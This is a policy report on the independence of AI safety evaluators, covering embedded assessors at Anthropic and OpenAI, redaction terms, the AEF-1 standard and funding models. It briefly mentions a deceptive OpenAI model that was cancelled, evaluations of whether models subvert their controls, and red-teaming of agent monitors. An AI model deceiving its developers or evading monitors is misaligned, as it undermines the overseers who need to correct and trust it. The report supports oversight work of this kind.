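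Italy makes drug companies pay for research that they don't control. Since 2005 they have had to give the Italian Medicines Agency 5% of what they spend on promoting drugs to doctors, and part of the money pays for independent studies. One of these studies, ShortHER, tested whether nine weeks of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab could replace the usual year. The drug's maker had little reason to run this trial, because a positive result would have cut its sales. The trial didn't show that nine weeks worked as well as a year, but the shorter course caused far fewer heart problems. The levy clearly pays for studies that companies would avoid, but it is much harder to tell whether it has made the published record as a whole less biased.

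The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, is probably the closest model for AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency and car and engine makers each provide about half of its core funding for research on air pollution. The funders can suggest topics, but one committee of independent scientists chooses the studies and another reviews the results. The institute publishes the results regardless of which side they support. At the tobacco industry's Center for Indoor Air Research, by contrast, company executives reviewed some of the projects.

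Its best-known test came in the 1990s, when industry groups disputed two studies linking fine particles to early death. The researchers wouldn't release their raw data because they had promised participants confidentiality, but they let a team chosen by the institute reanalyse it. In one study, the original researchers had found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, and the new team found 28%. The result was unwelcome to the companies that provided half the funding, but both sides had reason to trust it even though few people saw the data. This is one case, and its success wasn't due only to the institute's structure, since the original studies were sound.

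### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have started letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators see much more than people who test a finished model from outside, but the developer decides whom to let in.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, although a bank can't choose or remove its examiners.

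Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. But it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built (Sizov, 2026). METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and it says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Evaluators without shares can still have other commercial ties to that company. Accenture, for example, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so it may earn more if customers trust the model.

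In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but praises the choice of partners and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to embed evaluators (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

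The terms differ among the four. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, from early December, to study OpenAI's own alignment tests, and says this access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. If Transluce's staff had examined GPT-6.1 Astra, the deceptive model that OpenAI cancelled, they could have told that committee but not the public. Published assessments will therefore cover only models that OpenAI was willing to release. Even if the reports are accurate, readers could easily get too favorable a picture of what happens inside the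 company.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which a team of six is examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz quotes another term that looks more troublesome, under which Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a team skipped a test, OpenAI can decline to confirm it, and Apollo may then report only that the company declined. The rule has a decent purpose, because employees can be wrong and a casual remark is a weak basis for a public accusation.

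METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within the agreed scope. Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks is "a lot like" contract work. He also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

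Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is ordinary good practice for a security hole, because publishing it early would help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a model lies. Developers replace their models so quickly that, with a 60-day delay, the public might learn of a flaw only after most customers had moved on to another model.

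| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, under state rules | The auditor reports to the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Chance | A central pool | The same state rules | The auditor reports to the regulator, and others recheck some readings |
| Health Effects Institute | Independent scientists | Government and industry, about half each | The institute's researchers, within the limits of the data | The institute |
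| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI | Transluce, after redactions, on released models only |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Each company | Each company | Each company, by contract | Depends on the contract |

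METR and Transluce don't take fees from the developers, which makes them more financially independent than the old Gujarat auditors and most firms that audit company accounts. But the developer still chooses its evaluator and controls access, much as a Gujarat factory did under the old system. Nobody rechecks a random sample of the evaluators' work, either.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is an example of such terms in practice. METR put the rate at about twice the earlier one. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely, but METR said the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

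For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it described in October. The heavy redactions therefore show what a company will remove when it can remove nearly anything, but they are not a fair test of the narrower terms.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. There is a safety case for this, since a safety group that worries about AI speeding up AI research shouldn't want to publish a guide to doing it. But the information is also valuable to Anthropic's competitors, and an outsider can't tell whether safety or commercial concerns motivated any particular cut. Brinsa notes that METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it.

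A committee of the British parliament then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Anthropic could have offered to let a few MPs or officials read the report in private. The Health Effects Institute did much the same when it let a second team look at its confidential data.

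In addition to the redactions, the project lost a planned check of how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The check could have tested Anthropic's public statements about its priorities. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for dropping it, such as a lack of time, but in a publicly funded trial the company under study couldn't have made that decision.

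METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. The free tokens probably matter little, as free medicines mattered little in the CATIE trial, because METR could afford to buy its own tokens. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Donations don't reduce METR's risk of losing access, which only the companies can provide. METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The risk was similar in Gujarat, where an auditor who reported the truth could lose next year's fee.

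So far METR has criticised Anthropic anyway. Its review of the August risk report found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, which an auditor under the company's influence would be unlikely to write. But we can't see the criticisms that an evaluator leaves out.

### The auditors due under the White House Accord

In September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that, as Anthropic describes it, includes a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". This wording could cover either an accounting-style audit of a company's procedures or model testing by a group like METR. OpenAI has presented its four embedded assessors as part of keeping the pledge, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible.

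The companies have to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' December story "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor". Each company will therefore choose its auditor before the standards for passing an audit are settled.

When an AI developer selects and pays its own auditor, and can choose a different one next time, the arrangement is close to the system that failed in Gujarat. It may be worse, because Gujarat had legal limits and a regulator. However, a large audit firm has a reputation to protect, unlike most of Gujarat's auditors, which were small and unknown. A mistake in auditing an AI developer could also become very public if the developer's agents then hacked someone, though reputation is a weaker protection when harm takes years to appear.

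The government could adopt parts of the experiment's design without new funding. It could approve a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each company at random and have the companies pay a standard fee into a common account. A second auditor could repeat a random tenth of the tests. The main practical objection is that few organisations can do this work, and an evaluator needs months to learn how a developer's systems fit together. Assigning a new auditor every year would waste much of that time, so terms of two or three years might work better.

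### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce, publishes AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. A checklist at the end covers points such as whether any of the evaluator's staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Transluce plans to use the checklist to document its conditions at OpenAI.

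Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the critique of Meta's research discussed in earlier sections, thinks the standard has many loopholes. He first points out, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), that the checklist's employment question covers only people who work for the developer while evaluating it. Someone who left the company last month, or who has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no.

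One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment, and received an offer but declined it. METR correctly answered "No" under simultaneous employment on its checklist. It disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same report and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The example reflects much more poorly on the checklist than on METR, because a less careful evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks.

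Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of the journal *PNAS*, which require authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. For an evaluation finished in December 2026, that period would start in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the rule would cover nearly everyone who has moved between a developer and an evaluator during the current boom. They could still do the work, but they would have to disclose those ties to readers.

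Bak-Coleman finds a similar gap for competitors. AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still owns its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow Goodfire to assess OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

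AEF-1 also covers shares held by an evaluator's spouse or dependants, but it has no specific item for an evaluator whose sister founded the company.

A broader objection concerns donors. In an earlier article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced how wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Staff also move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks how we would feel if oil companies' investors had funded the groups that inspect oil companies.

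A rough calculation shows why a donor's investments could matter. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of a developer's shares and gives an evaluator $10 million. If the evaluator's report moves the share price by 1%, the donor gains or loses $10 million, as much as the whole gift. AEF-1 doesn't require the evaluator to disclose the donor's stake.

It's less clear which way donors' interests would bias the results. A donor who owns shares in an AI developer profits from reassuring results, but the same donor may fear human extinction and welcome alarming ones. Donors may also practise industrial selection by funding people who already share their views, and no rule about evaluators' own shares would prevent that.

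Bak-Coleman's evidence is a set of connections between people and organisations. He hasn't compared the conclusions of connected and unconnected evaluators, as Barnes and Bero did for reviews of passive smoking. That comparison would be difficult at present, because there may be too few unconnected evaluators with the necessary skills and access.

People involved in the forum responded to his first article by pointing him to AEF-1. He was unpersuaded, and wrote the second article about it. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy is stricter than the checklist in one way, because staff must write down the details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment "materially less". That could catch a job offer or a sister's shares. But the policy relies on evaluators to judge their own conflicts, and people usually judge themselves leniently.

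Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He replies that he is criticising the structure, regardless of what any individual intends. This reply seems too quick, because selling the shares does remove one financial interest, even if old friendships and the hope of another job remain. His strongest point is about future access, which AEF-1 can't fix because no rule that evaluators write for themselves can oblige a company to invite them back.

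### Why close access may be worth the ties

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can usually test only what the developer sells. Most of the interesting evidence about AI risk is in unreleased models, training records and what staff know. Anthropic argues that it can't publish all of this evidence, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, and that giving a few trusted outsiders deep access is the best substitute.

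The evaluators' record gives this argument some support. The public learned that Anthropic had been less sure than it sounded in its August risk report only because METR saw a private version. METR staff have also spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor internal agents, at Anthropic in March and later at OpenAI, and found new weaknesses both times. All of this work required access that a fully independent professor with an ordinary subscription would not have had.

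Giving evaluators more access also creates risks for the companies. METR had two security incidents in early 2026, when attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Still, a developer may have legitimate security reasons for hesitating to share its secrets with a small non-profit.

Evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, according to Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as reported by EconoTimes. Current arrangements are weakest on repeatability. Six people from one organisation looked at Anthropic's evidence, and the company then removed most of the best evidence from their report, so it's hard to see who would find an honest mistake in their work.

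A second team with the same access would help a good deal, even if Anthropic kept every redaction. The two teams wouldn't share their conclusions until both had finished. Readers still couldn't see the evidence, but they would know whether the two teams had interpreted it the same way. Ideally the second team would have different funders and different views about how dangerous AI is.

### Pooling the money

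Evaluators can refuse fees only while donors are willing to fund them. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support enough evaluators and proposes that the leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, would bring the companies together and provide the initial funding.

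The sums would be small for the companies. A 0.1% charge on Anthropic's annualized August revenue of $65 billion would raise $65 million a year, nearly as much as METR raised in a recent six-month period. If the charge rose with revenue, as Italy's levy rises with spending on promotion, the developers with the most customers would pay the most.

A pooled fund stops any single company from rewarding a friendly evaluator with a bigger fee, but it doesn't remove interests that all the companies share. Several competing tobacco companies funded the Council for Tobacco Research, and all of them wanted doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. AI developers might similarly disagree about whose model is safest while all preferring that evaluators not recommend a pause. An industry body that hands out the money could favour evaluators who never raise the subject.

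Who controls the spending matters more than who provides the money. In Gujarat, the researchers ran the pool of money that paid the auditors, and auditors were assigned at random. At the Health Effects Institute, car makers and a regulator that often wants the opposite answer contribute equal amounts, and neither picks the scientists. An AI fund could copy this by having governments provide half the money and an independent board choose the evaluators.

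Even with a well-run fund, developers would still control access and could revoke an evaluator's access after a harsh report. The simplest remedy is to require a developer to admit whichever evaluator the board sends and to get the board's agreement before removing one. Developers could promise this voluntarily, but those that most need checking are the least likely to do so, so it would probably take a law in the end.
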